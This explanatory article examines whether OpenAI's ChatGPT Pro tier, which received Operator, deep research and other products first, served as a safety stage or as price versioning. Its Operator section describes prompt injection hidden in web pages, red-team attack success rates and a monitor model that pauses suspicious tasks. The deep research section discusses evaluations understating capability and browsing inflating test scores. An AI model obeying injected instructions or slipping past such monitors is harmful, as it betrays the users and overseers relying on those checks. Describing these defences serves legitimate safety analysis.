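# ChatGPT Pro and early access to OpenAI's reasoning models and agents

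## ChatGPT Pro and the products its subscribers received first

ChatGPT Pro is OpenAI's top subscription for individual users of its AI chatbot, ChatGPT. It launched on 5 December 2024 at $200 a month, ten times the price of ChatGPT Plus, which had been the top individual plan. By late 2026 Pro had three tiers, priced from $100 to $500 a month. In the two years after the launch, OpenAI gave Pro subscribers several new models and agents before people on cheaper plans could use them. Plus subscribers waited from a few days to about six months, and never received some of the products.

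Releasing a product first to a small paying group can make the release safer, because fewer people encounter its early failures and the company can see what goes wrong before giving more people access. It can also be a way to sell something scarce to whoever will pay the most. OpenAI has given both kinds of reason, sometimes for the same product.

### The plan at launch

At launch, OpenAI attributed Pro's $200 price to the cost of computing and gave no safety reason for the new tier. It said that more capable models take more computation to run, and that Pro would give "scaled access" to the best of them. Subscribers got unlimited use of o1, then the company's most capable model, and of the smaller o1-mini, the general-purpose GPT-4o and a voice mode. They also got o1 pro mode, which no other plan included. OpenAI aimed the plan at researchers, engineers and others who needed "research-grade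 intelligence" every day. It promised to add more features that use a lot of computing power, and to bring many of them to its other subscribers eventually.

OpenAI awarded ten free Pro subscriptions to medical researchers at American institutions, including a specialist in the genes behind rare diseases and a researcher on ageing and dementia. It planned to award more in other fields.

Pro cost $200 a month and ranked above the free service and Plus, which cost $20 a month. Organisations bought different plans: Team for small workplaces, Enterprise for large ones and Edu for universities. Pro subscribers got early access to new products, as Plus subscribers had before them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus included early access to experimental features from its start in February 2023, and its subscribers were the first ChatGPT users to get GPT-4 that March and a web-browsing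 beta that May. OpenAI switched browsing off in July 2023 because users who asked for the full text of a web page could sometimes get it, and Plus subscribers didn't get browsing back until late September.

### o1 pro mode

o1 is a reasoning model: a language model that OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Older chatbots begin their reply almost at once. A reasoning model first generates a long stretch of intermediate working, in which it can try an approach, find an error and start again. This helps most in mathematics, science and programming. It also means that the quality of an answer depends partly on how much computation the company is willing to spend on that one question, after all the training is over.

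o1 pro mode raises that spending. It is a version of o1 that uses more computation per question, and its answers take long enough that ChatGPT displays a progress bar and sends a notification when the answer is ready. OpenAI did not explain how the mode uses the extra computation.

The main benefit OpenAI advertised was reliability, which it measured with a stricter test than usual. Under "4/4 reliability", a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all four attempts. If a model has probability $p_i$ of answering question $i$ correctly on a single try, its ordinary score is the average of the $p_i$. If the attempts are independent, its 4/4 score is the average of $p_i^4$. A model with a 90% chance on every question scores 90% on the ordinary test but only about 66% on the strict one, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. A model that always solves nine questions in ten and never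 solves the tenth scores 90% on both. The gap between the two scores measures inconsistency, which matters to someone who will ask a question once and act on the answer.

OpenAI ran the test on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), Codeforces programming contests and GPQA Diamond (a set of PhD-level science questions), and o1 pro mode beat both o1 and the earlier o1-preview. For Codeforces, where contestants may submit several solutions, OpenAI counted the worst of four samples as each submission. These are OpenAI's own measurements of how useful the mode is, and they don't bear on whether a limited release made anything safer.

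Ordinary o1 went to Plus and Team subscribers on the day Pro went on sale, so Pro buyers weren't the first to get a new model. They got a more expensive way of running a model that the much larger Plus audience could also use, along with freedom from usage caps. From the first day, Plus subscribers were exposed to any failures o1 had in ordinary use. Of the three early cases, o1 pro mode therefore gives the weakest support for describing Pro as a safety stage.

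o1 pro mode never reached Plus. On 10 June 2025, 187 days after the launch, OpenAI replaced it with o3-pro, a similar mode of the newer o3 model, for Pro and Team subscribers. Enterprise and Edu followed a week later. OpenAI referred anyone who wanted safety details on o3-pro to its existing report on o3, because the underlying model was the same.

### Operator

The second case was a new kind of product called an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by itself rather than only replying with text as a chatbot does. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), published on 23 January, offered Pro subscribers in the United States an agent that works through its own web browser. A user could, for example, give it a shopping list and have it fill a basket at an online grocer.

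Operator ran on a model OpenAI called the Computer-Using Agent. The model combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts at a task. At each step, the software took a screenshot of the browser, and the model chose whether to click, scroll or type. This let it use ordinary websites without a special connection to them.

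Errors in such a system can cost money or expose private data, so OpenAI required human involvement at several points. Users typed passwords and payment details themselves, and Operator collected no screenshots while they did. The agent was supposed to get the user's approval before placing an order or sending an email. It declined bank transfers and required close supervision by the user on email and financial sites. A second model monitored its behaviour for signs of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page. This model could pause the task if it detected something suspicious.

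OpenAI released Operator as a "research preview", its label for a product that some people may use while the company is still changing it. Unlike at the launch of Pro, it gave safety as a reason for the small audience: "To ensure a safe and iterative rollout, we are starting small." It wanted to learn from users and refine the product, and planned to extend access to the Plus, Team and Enterprise plans once it was "confident in its safety and usability at scale". This condition was loose, because OpenAI gave no error rate or test result that an outsider could check.

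The wider release came as a different product, ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced on 17 July, 175 days after Operator. It combined Operator's browser with deep research (described below), a command-line terminal and connections to a user's own accounts. OpenAI announced it for Pro, Plus and Team together, but only Pro subscribers received it that day. BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High, Plus Users Can't Even Try* (2025) reported that OpenAI had postponed the start for Plus and Team until Monday 21 July, blaming higher-than-expected demand. On 24 July OpenAI announced that every Plus and Team subscriber now had access, according to BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* (2025). Plus subscribers therefore waited 179 to 182 days after Operator's release for a similar product. Enterprise and Edu customers got the agent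 on 8 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) release notes.

Plus subscribers therefore never used Operator as a separate product, and the agent they received instead could do more. OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened the controls from the preview, but that the new agent's overall risk was higher because it had more tools and would reach more people. The Operator preview could test only some parts of that agent, and nobody on any plan had tried the whole combination in a public preview before its release.

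### Deep research

On 2 February 2025, ten days after Operator, OpenAI released a second agent, deep research, to Pro subscribers. It takes a question, searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks so that it could plan a search, follow up on what it found and backtrack from dead ends. OpenAI reported in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that the agent, using browsing and programming tools, correctly answered 26.6% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge, compared with 9.1% for o1. OpenAI also warned that the agent could invent facts or mistake rumours for authoritative information, and that it often failed to convey how uncertain its conclusions were.

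Pro subscribers could run up to 100 queries a month. OpenAI gave two reasons for starting with them. The first was computing power. The agent uses more computation the longer it works on a query, and in the company's own tests it did better when allowed more steps. OpenAI was preparing a cheaper version on a smaller model, which would allow higher limits for all paying users. The second reason was safety. OpenAI would monitor the first release and test further, in line with its policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems step by step and learning from their use. If the safety checks continued to meet its standards, Plus subscribers would get access in about a month.

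Plus subscribers got it on 25 February, after 23 days. OpenAI needed to run more tests and find more computing capacity before it could widen access. Three weeks was long enough to do both, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the delay.

Some of those checks came from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for rating a model's severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and deciding whether to release it. Under the version in force that February, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place, on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI rated the model behind deep research Medium. Five months later, it chose to treat ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence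 that the agent could do this and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI normally reports such ratings in a system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests and safeguards. It promised to publish the card for deep research on the day Plus subscribers got access, so Pro subscribers had no card in the meantime.

### The launches that came to Pro first

Many later releases also started on the more expensive plans, but Pro subscribers did not always get them before everyone else. The table below includes a product only if Pro had it before both Plus and OpenAI's standard business plan (first called Team, later Business), and if the delay was a separate release stage rather than part of a rollout over a few days. "Next tier" means the first cheaper plan to get the product.

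| Product | Pro | Next tier | Days between | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 pro mode | 5 December 2024 | Never reached Plus; o3-pro replaced it on 10 June 2025 | – | Extra computing power |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 (US) | 17 July 2025, inside ChatGPT agent; Plus and Team access 21–24 July | 175 to the launch, 179–182 to access | Safe, gradual rollout; learning from users |
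| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | Computing power; monitoring and further safety tests |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 5 March 2025 | 6 | Shortage of GPUs, the chips that run the models |
| Pulse | 25 September 2025 | Never reached Plus; OpenAI announced its end on 17 June 2026 | – | "Early preview"; no reason for choosing Pro in the release notes |
| Finances | 15 May 2026 (US) | 26 June 2026 (US) | 42 | None in the release notes |
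| Dots | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 64 | Computing power; learning how people use them |

GPT-4.5, a large general-purpose model, reached Plus subscribers shortly after Pro subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had wanted to release it to both groups at the same time but had run out of GPUs. In August 2025, when OpenAI brought several older models back for paying users, it kept GPT-4.5 for Pro alone, again "due to GPUs".

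Pulse researched topics overnight, drawing on a user's past chats, and delivered a daily set of updates. It was available only to Pro subscribers until OpenAI closed it and moved its function into scheduled tasks, which Plus subscribers also had. Finances, which lets users connect their bank accounts and ask questions about their spending, expanded from Pro to Plus in six weeks and to free users in October 2026.

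Dots are agents that keep working between conversations, each with its own computer in the cloud. OpenAI offered them at launch to Pro and to its Business Premium plan, with a trial version for Enterprise, so Pro came first only among plans for individuals. According to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, Altman said the launch was limited because dots use a lot of computing power and because a limited release would help both OpenAI and its users learn what people do with them. OpenAI then tested dots on Plus before fully releasing them there, a step it had not taken in the earlier launches. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents on its $20 per month Plus*, reported on 20 November that the company was trying them on the cheaper plan, and Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, described a test with selected subscribers.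 The full release to Plus, described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, followed on 2 December. OpenAI told Ortiz that efficiency gains had made it possible.

The table omits several well-known launches. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, opened to Pro, Team and Enterprise together in May 2025, and o3-pro reached Team on the same day as Pro. ChatGPT Work, a general agent for longer office tasks, reached Pro, Enterprise and Edu in July 2026, and Plus and Business only days later. The model GPT-6.1 Sol did start with Pro subscribers in September 2026, but OpenAI recorded no separate date for Plus. One product, a tool for recording meetings, reached Team two weeks before Pro.

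Computing power is a stated reason in four of the table's seven rows, and safety is one in two, Operator and deep research, which both launched in the plan's first two months. This is weak evidence about motives, since a short release note may leave out a reason that mattered inside the company. Still, the case that Pro served as a safety stage has to rest mostly on those two launches.

OpenAI also released some products first to small groups that were not limited to Pro subscribers. In January 2026 it opened Health, which connects ChatGPT to a user's medical records, to a small group from a waitlist open to users on free and paid plans. Six months later it extended the feature to adults in the United States on all of those plans, with changes that drew on the early users' feedback. By contrast, Finances, which handles similarly sensitive data, began that same year with Pro subscribers. When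 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first gave access to a limited set of organisations rather than to Pro subscribers.

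## The argument that early access for Pro users is a safety stage

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives the fullest safety case for starting with Pro subscribers. Before the launch, OpenAI asked outside testers in twenty countries to get around Operator's safeguards, a practice known as red teaming. Because the agent worked on the live internet, OpenAI advised the testers to avoid tasks that could do real harm, and in some cases they built mock websites, databases or emails for their tests instead. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers' findings might therefore miss the worst risks. So it released Operator to a limited group first, to "allow close monitoring of real-world usage" and strengthen the safeguards before a broader release.

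OpenAI had used this reasoning before. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It released new systems gradually, "to a steadily broadening group of people", and improved them as it learned. OpenAI cited the same idea for deep research in 2025, calling it the "principle of iterative deployment".

The argument has four premises:

1. Tests before release miss some failures.
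2. Real use by a small group reveals some of the failures that the tests missed.
3. While the group is small, those failures do less harm and are easier to undo.
4. What the company learns decides when it gives more people access.

The conclusion follows only if all four hold. A company could learn a great deal from early users and still widen access on a date it had already picked. The early release would then be useful research but would do little to protect people on the cheaper plans.

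### Tests before release miss some failures

OpenAI has good evidence for this premise. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. The episode supports a limited first release, but because the use was internal, it does not show that the first users should be paying subscribers.

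For deep research, OpenAI made a more technical argument. In OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), it described its Preparedness evaluations, the tests behind its ratings of severe risk, as a lower bound on what the model can do. A test records only what a model did under the conditions that the testers tried. Let $s(m)$ be the model's score when someone uses method $m$, which might be a particular prompt, some extra training or a set of software tools. Testers who have tried a set of methods $M$ know the best score within that set. The best score over all possible methods is at least as high:

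$$\max_{m \in M} s(m) \le \sup_{m} s(m)$$

OpenAI listed several things that could create a gap, including better prompts, further training, longer runs and unforeseen interactions. It also said that people and models can reliably grade only some kinds of tasks. It concluded that it needed to monitor how people used the model after release.

That follows, but it is an argument for monitoring at any scale. A large audience will try more methods than a small one, so the lower bound alone gives no reason to start small. The reason to start small is to leave room for error when tests may understate a model's abilities. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), recommends that developers consider such a "margin of safety", and a larger one where a risk is more severe or less certain. Deep research was a good candidate for a large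 margin. OpenAI rated it Medium for chemical and biological threats, but several tests indicated that the company's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A model that could do so would have been rated High, which would have ruled out release unless safeguards lowered the rating.

OpenAI also said that web browsing can inflate deep research's scores, because the model may find the answer to a published test online instead of working it out. In capture-the-flag exercises, for example, the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string, but the model can look up a published solution. OpenAI included such attempts in its most generous estimate of the model's hacking ability, and the result was still below High.

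The premise would be weaker if testers had already recorded most of the failures that appeared after release. Before releasing Operator to paying users, OpenAI knew that the agent misread long strings of characters on a screen and could send an email to the wrong person.

### Early users reveal some of what the tests missed

OpenAI expected to "learn quickly" from Operator's small audience. It also said this to a reader of its newsletter for educators who worried that the agent would make cheating easier. The company planned to look for unreported problems too, using automated and human review to identify new threats and update the safeguards.

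Common failures should show up quickly among Pro users. OpenAI tested a version of Operator without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, and counted 13 errors that caused at least some nuisance. A few hundred subscribers would run into errors that frequent on the first day. Whether they would encounter a rare failure depends on how many subscribers there are and how they use the product.

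Early access is less likely to expose failures that require an attacker. Attackers have little reason to hide malicious instructions on web pages while few people use the agent that might read them, so a preview with few incidents is weak evidence that the product will resist attacks once it is popular. The premise that early access exposes problems OpenAI's own testing misses would also be doubtful if every change the company made between the preview and the wider release fixed a problem its testers had already found.

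### A small group suffers less harm

If $N$ users each give an agent $k$ tasks, and the agent makes a harmful error on a fraction $p$ of them, the expected number of harmful errors is $Nkp$. Starting with fewer users lowers this total proportionally but doesn't change $p$, so a Pro subscriber ran the same risk on each task as a Plus subscriber would have.

The size of the audience has even less to do with whether an error can be undone. A user could have reversed eight of the 13 errors in OpenAI's test within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI dealt with these mainly by having Operator ask for approval before it acted, which it estimated cut the risk by about 90%. If that reduction applied evenly,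 roughly one such error would remain in 100 tasks. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the finished model asked for approval in 92% of the cases where it should have.

OpenAI can reverse the release itself. It runs Operator on its own computers, so it can tighten a safeguard or withdraw the product for everyone at once. It can also act quickly. After testers discovered new attacks in one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised the share of prompt injections that its monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. This is an advantage, but OpenAI would have it with a large audience too. A small audience mainly limits how much goes wrong before the repair.

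The premise is weakest for harms that a single user could cause. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a smaller audience would make it less likely that a person who wanted to do so had access, but it would not limit the damage that person could do. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quoted a related objection from Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He argued that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully dealt with them. Releasing to everyone at once would be worse, but OpenAI could also have tested for longer or chosen its first users by some means other than a subscription.

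### Usage limits as a safeguard

A developer can also reduce exposure by limiting how much each person can use a model. OpenAI relied on such limits when it rated deep research Medium for persuasion, the risk that people use a model to change others' beliefs or actions. OpenAI said the model wrote "impressive structured arguments" but judged it ill-suited to mass persuasion because it was slow, used a lot of computing power and had low rate limits. The company expected a propagandist to prefer something cheaper, faster and less verbose.

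At launch, a Pro subscriber paid $200 a month for at most 100 queries, or at least $2 a report. Producing 10,000 different reports in a month would have required 100 accounts and $20,000. That expense would deter a casual spammer more than a government, and it would do little to stop a campaign that needed only many copies of one good text.

The argument would also hold only briefly, because OpenAI was already preparing a cheaper version of deep research that would be faster and have higher limits. These changes would remove each of the features that made the model unattractive to a propagandist, and the judgement would then have to be redone.

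When OpenAI moved Operator to the newer o3 model, it still listed rate limits among its safeguards against large-scale abuse. But a company can cap each account on any plan. A cap of ten queries a month for everyone would restrict a propagandist at least as well as a cap of 100 for people who pay $200, so the risk of abuse is a reason to set low limits, not to start with Pro.

### What OpenAI learns decides when access widens

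This premise separates a safety stage from an ordinary early release, and OpenAI supported it least. After releasing deep research to Pro users, OpenAI did take time before the Plus release for more human probing and automated tests of selected risks. But by its own account, it did this because its first round of testing had shown ways to improve its methods, not because of anything Pro subscribers had done.

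OpenAI had also announced the likely date of wider access in advance, so access would widen unless the safety checks stopped it. The main published standard, the Preparedness Framework's limit of Medium risk, was the same for small and large audiences. Deep research had to meet it before any Pro subscriber could use the agent, so the limit can't explain why Plus subscribers had to wait.

The order in which OpenAI released Operator is hard to reconcile with the argument that it simply widened access as its confidence grew. On 11 March 2025, 47 days after the launch and four months before Plus subscribers got a comparable agent, OpenAI offered the underlying model to selected software developers. It acknowledged that this brought new risks. Developers could change the model's basic instructions, run it outside a browser and use it at greater volume, and the model completed only 38.1% of the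 tasks on OSWorld, a test of general computer use. The developer release was a limited preview with extra monitoring, and developers may be better than most people at noticing faults. Still, OpenAI moved to a riskier setting before it moved to a larger consumer audience.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems may differ a lot from their predecessors. ChatGPT agent differed a lot from Operator because it had a terminal and connections to users' accounts.

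The best evidence for the premise would be a case in which something early subscribers encountered delayed a wider release or changed its terms. The 2026 pause is a similar case, but it involved internal users. In the launch texts for Operator and deep research, OpenAI didn't commit to delaying a wider release or changing its terms in response to any specific finding.

### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI had released a model in stages before. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), but withheld it because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a much smaller version instead. OpenAI's May update to *Better language models and their implications* (2019) defined staged release as the gradual release of a family of models, with time between releases for people to assess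 the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each stage.

Anyone could download the 124-million-parameter version from February, the 355-million version from May, the 774-million version from August and the full model from November. Four research institutions studied the full model before its release. In August, OpenAI warned that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could change its plans for releasing the full model.

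The findings were mixed. In a Cornell University survey, people scored the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to go ahead. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, and it released the full model. Others had already published larger models by then, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to provide a test case of a complete staged release.

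In 2019, OpenAI first released weaker versions of GPT-2 to the public for free, and only research partners got early access to the full model. In 2025, it gave the whole product first to people who paid for Pro. The newer method is easier to reverse, since nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Even a planned delay can fail once the files exist outside the developer's control. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service. But the GPT-2 release produced better public evidence, because named researchers studied stated questions and OpenAI published results when it released the full model.

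OpenAI has since become more critical of the GPT-2 precedent. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, it described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution". It attributed this to a former belief that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at cognitive work, would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, disagreed. Nolan reported that he said on X that GPT-2 had "foreshadowed" iterative deployment and that the caution was not based on any such belief. He was defending his own work, but the 2019 announcement supports him, because OpenAI gave misuse as its reason and did not mention artificial general intelligence. Brundage was more worried that OpenAI now wanted overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back. If so, OpenAI would rarely delay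 a launch because of what it found in a preview.

### The marks of a safety stage

Outsiders can't easily check the premises, but they can check whether a launch has the four features of a safety stage: a test before entry, smaller exposure, observation of use, and a condition the product must meet before more people get it. The table shows what OpenAI offered for each when it launched the two agents.

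| Mark | Operator | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Test before entry | Red teaming and risk evaluations, with results on launch day | Safety tests and a Medium rating, with detailed results only at the Plus release |
| Smaller exposure | Pro subscribers in the United States | Pro subscribers, with up to 100 queries a month |
| Observation of use | Automated and human review | Close monitoring of the first release |
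| Condition for widening | Confidence in "safety and usability at scale" | Safety checks that continue to meet release standards |

Operator's test is better documented. In January 2025 The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, wrote that concern about prompt injection had delayed the launch. OpenAI then published its results on 31 attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Of these, 62% worked on the model without safeguards and 23% on the final model. OpenAI reviewed the remaining cases by hand and considered only one truly concerning, which the separate monitor caught.

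Both launches therefore had the first three marks, at least by OpenAI's account. They had the fourth only in general terms. Operator's condition was too loose for outsiders to check, and OpenAI did not set a different standard for deep research on Plus than on Pro.

Official guidance treats limited release as a precaution. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested starting with a limited audience and expanding gradually, for example by having cybersecurity professionals fix bugs first. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes phased access that widens after successful monitoring, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

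Neither recommends choosing the first users by price. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral third party decide who gets early access. This would bring in a wider range of uses and reassure auditors that they wouldn't lose access for publishing unflattering results. Selling access helps a little, since a critic with $200 doesn't need OpenAI's invitation, but it doesn't bring in people who would use the product differently and can't afford it. OpenAI wrote that it might limit a future model to "trusted users" if the risks became unacceptable, but paying for Pro doesn't make someone a trusted user.

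## The argument that the Pro tier rations computing power and earns revenue

OpenAI justified Pro's price by the cost of computing, not by safety, and advertised the plan as a way to "be at the cutting edge of advancements in AI". Taken at face value, this describes a product for people who want the newest models and will pay for the computing power behind them. On this reading, Pro subscribers are paying partly to get those models weeks or months before Plus subscribers do.

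This argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that OpenAI is rationing, which means it has too few chips to serve everyone and charges a high price to keep demand within its capacity. The other is that OpenAI is versioning, which means it sells early access as a feature and would keep some products off the cheaper plan even if it had chips to spare. If OpenAI is only rationing, Plus subscribers should get a product soon after new chips arrive or the model becomes cheaper to run. If it is versioning, it has a reason to make them wait as long as the wait helps sell Pro.

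### How versioning works

Versioning is a form of price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices according to what they are willing to pay. A seller usually can't tell which customers would pay more, and those customers have no reason to admit it. So the seller offers a better and a worse version at different prices and lets people choose. Book publishers do this when they release a hardback months before the cheaper paperback.

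A hypothetical company has 100 heavy users and 900 casual users. The heavy users value its full product at $250 a month and a basic version at $60. The casual users value either version at $25. Leaving costs aside for now, if the company sells only the full product at one price, it can earn at most $25,000 a month, either by charging $250 and selling only to the heavy users or by charging $25 and selling to everyone. If it sells the full product at $200 and the basic version at $20, it earns $20,000 from the heavy users and $18,000 from the casual users, for a total of $38,000 a month.

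The heavy users still choose the expensive version. It costs them $50 less than they think it is worth, while the basic version costs $40 less than they think that is worth. In general, if heavy users value the full product at $v_F$ and the basic one at $v_B$, and the basic one costs $p_B$, the company can charge for the full product at most

$$p_F = v_F - v_B + p_B$$

Here that limit is $250 − $60 + $20 = $210. The limit falls by a dollar for each extra dollar of value that heavy users place on the basic version. If the company added a feature that raised this value from $60 to $80, the limit would drop to $190. At a price of $200, all the heavy users would then switch to the basic version, and revenue would fall from $38,000 to $20,000. Casual users would not have paid more for the feature, so the company loses no revenue from them by leaving it out of the basic version.

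Holding a product back from Plus subscribers for a few weeks also gives people a reason to buy Pro, but only for those weeks. Once Plus subscribers have deep research, only people who want a higher limit have a reason to buy Pro for it. A company that sells early access therefore needs to keep releasing new products. In early 2025, OpenAI gave Pro subscribers Operator, deep research and GPT-4.5 within five weeks. The timing is weak evidence of a sales plan, because a company that was simply finishing many products at once would also have released them close together.

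Some of Pro's early customers resembled the heavy users in the example. The essay *We're in Deep Research* collected reactions from the agent's first days. Siqi Chen, who was paying a private team $150,000 to research treatments for his daughter's brain tumour, wrote that deep research and o3 were already worth more to him than that. Another user would have paid $200 a month for deep research alone, and more if OpenAI had limited his use. The essay quoted these enthusiasts for their praise, but a company needs only a few such customers to make an expensive version worthwhile.

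### Shortages of chips

The clearest case of rationing is GPT-4.5, which reached Plus six days after Pro because OpenAI had run out of GPUs. Altman called the model "giant" and "expensive" and, Quartz reported, blamed the shortage on surges in growth that were hard to predict. TechSpot reported that users had noticed slow replies from GPT-4o in the preceding weeks, which fits a shortage. OpenAI expected to add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and then extend the model to Plus. Such a short delay would be expected if OpenAI was rationing computing power, while six days of exclusive use would give customers very little reason to buy Pro.

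But even in this case, a shortage explains only why some users had to wait, not why OpenAI served Pro subscribers and developers first. It could have drawn lots, opened a waitlist or given every paying user a few messages a day. Companies normally favor the customers who pay most, and doing so made Pro more attractive without requiring more chips.

A monthly fee is also a clumsy way to ration computing power, because it limits how many people have access but not how much each of them uses. On an unlimited plan, one more question costs the subscriber nothing. The people most willing to pay $200 are often those who plan to use the product most, so a high fee can leave a company with fewer users and a heavier load from each. The cap of 100 deep research queries a month did more than the price to limit the load any one subscriber could put on OpenAI's hardware.

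On 10 September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscriptions and upgrades to its $200 plan. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that demand for GPT-6 Astra had exceeded the company's capacity once the model reached paying users. Thibault Sottiaux, a product executive at OpenAI, said that the $200 plan put the most strain on its systems. OpenAI had also paused sign-ups for the $20 Plus plan in November 2023. Its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts that year to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, but this was still not enough to meet demand in September 2026.

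When the shortages became severe, OpenAI closed the plan to new subscribers and left existing ones alone. This suggests that the shortages were real but that OpenAI was not using price to ration at that point, since it could have charged more until enough people dropped out.

### What Pro costs and earns

In January 2025, a month after the launch, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was losing money on Pro. ITPro quoted his reason: "People use it much more than we expected." A follower asked whether the loss was deliberate, to make the service look good. Altman replied, "No, I personally chose the price and thought we would make some money." Fortune (2025) reported that the computing power that runs ChatGPT was OpenAI's biggest cost.

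Altman's admission that he misjudged the price is good evidence that OpenAI meant Pro to be profitable, since he had little to gain by making it. It doesn't show that Pro kept losing money, because he was describing a plan with unlimited o1, before OpenAI had released Operator or deep research.

The loss also shows that the invented example leaves out the cost of serving each user. Suppose the basic version costs nothing to run. If each heavy user of the full version costs more than $130 a month to serve, the company would make more money by dropping that version and selling the basic one to everybody at $25. A company that uses versioning may therefore still need usage limits to keep down the cost of serving heavy users.

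Altman's other well-known remark on costs seems to point the other way. *We're in Deep Research* reproduced a post in which he described deep research as "50 cents of compute for 500 dollars of value". At 50 cents a query, a Pro subscriber who used all 100 monthly queries would cost OpenAI $50 a month, a quarter of the subscription price. Altman was planning about 10 queries a month for Plus, which would cost $5, also a quarter of the price. On these figures, OpenAI could have covered the cost of deep research on Plus from the first day.

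Even if each query cost little, OpenAI might have lacked the chips to serve every paying subscriber. ChatGPT had about 15.5 million paying subscribers at the end of 2024, of whom perhaps 125,000 had Pro (estimated below). If everyone used their full allowance, Pro subscribers would run 12.5 million queries a month and the rest about 155 million, roughly twelve times as many. The 50-cent figure is also uncertain, because Altman offered it as a slogan and gave no breakdown.

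The essayist would gladly have bought unlimited queries at 50 cents each, but OpenAI didn't sell any beyond the cap. A company that only needed to cover its costs would have sold them. Either a shortage of chips or a wish to keep the product exclusive would explain the refusal.

Altman gave a slightly different reason in September 2025, when he wrote that some new features would start on Pro "because of the associated costs". Tom's Guide quoted his post in *ChatGPT is getting some exciting new features*. Because this reason is about expense, a delivery of new chips wouldn't remove it. Four days after the post, OpenAI launched Pulse, which did research overnight and used computing power even when subscribers asked for nothing. Cost is a plausible reason for keeping such a product off a $20 plan, but Altman had said that features would be limited to Pro "initially", and Pulse never reached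 Plus.

The best early estimate of Pro's revenue comes from The Information, a technology news site. It estimated at least $25 million a month, a figure it considered conservative, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Pro generates at least $25 million per month for OpenAI*. At $200 each, that means at least 125,000 subscribers. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT Pro sales are off to a strong start in 2025* used data on customers' transactions instead, and found that Pro accounted for 0.7% of OpenAI's paying customers and nearly 5.8% of its consumer sales at the start of January 2025.

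The two estimates roughly agree. 125,000 Pro subscribers would be 0.8% of ChatGPT's 15.5 million paying subscribers. The Information put ChatGPT's revenue at $333 million or more a month at the end of 2024 and $415 million by the following spring. According to AIN's *OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT grew 30% in three months* (2025), those totals leave out Pro and the enterprise plans. If $25 million a month is added for Pro, it accounts for about 6% or 7% of subscription income.

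The only figure for 2026 is a forecast by OpenAI, reported by The Information, that the number of Pro subscribers would double but stay below 1% of about 122 million consumer subscribers. That is at most about 1.2 million people, who would pay just under $3 billion a year at $200 a month. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). So Pro is probably a small part of the business, especially since OpenAI now earns more from organisations than from consumers.

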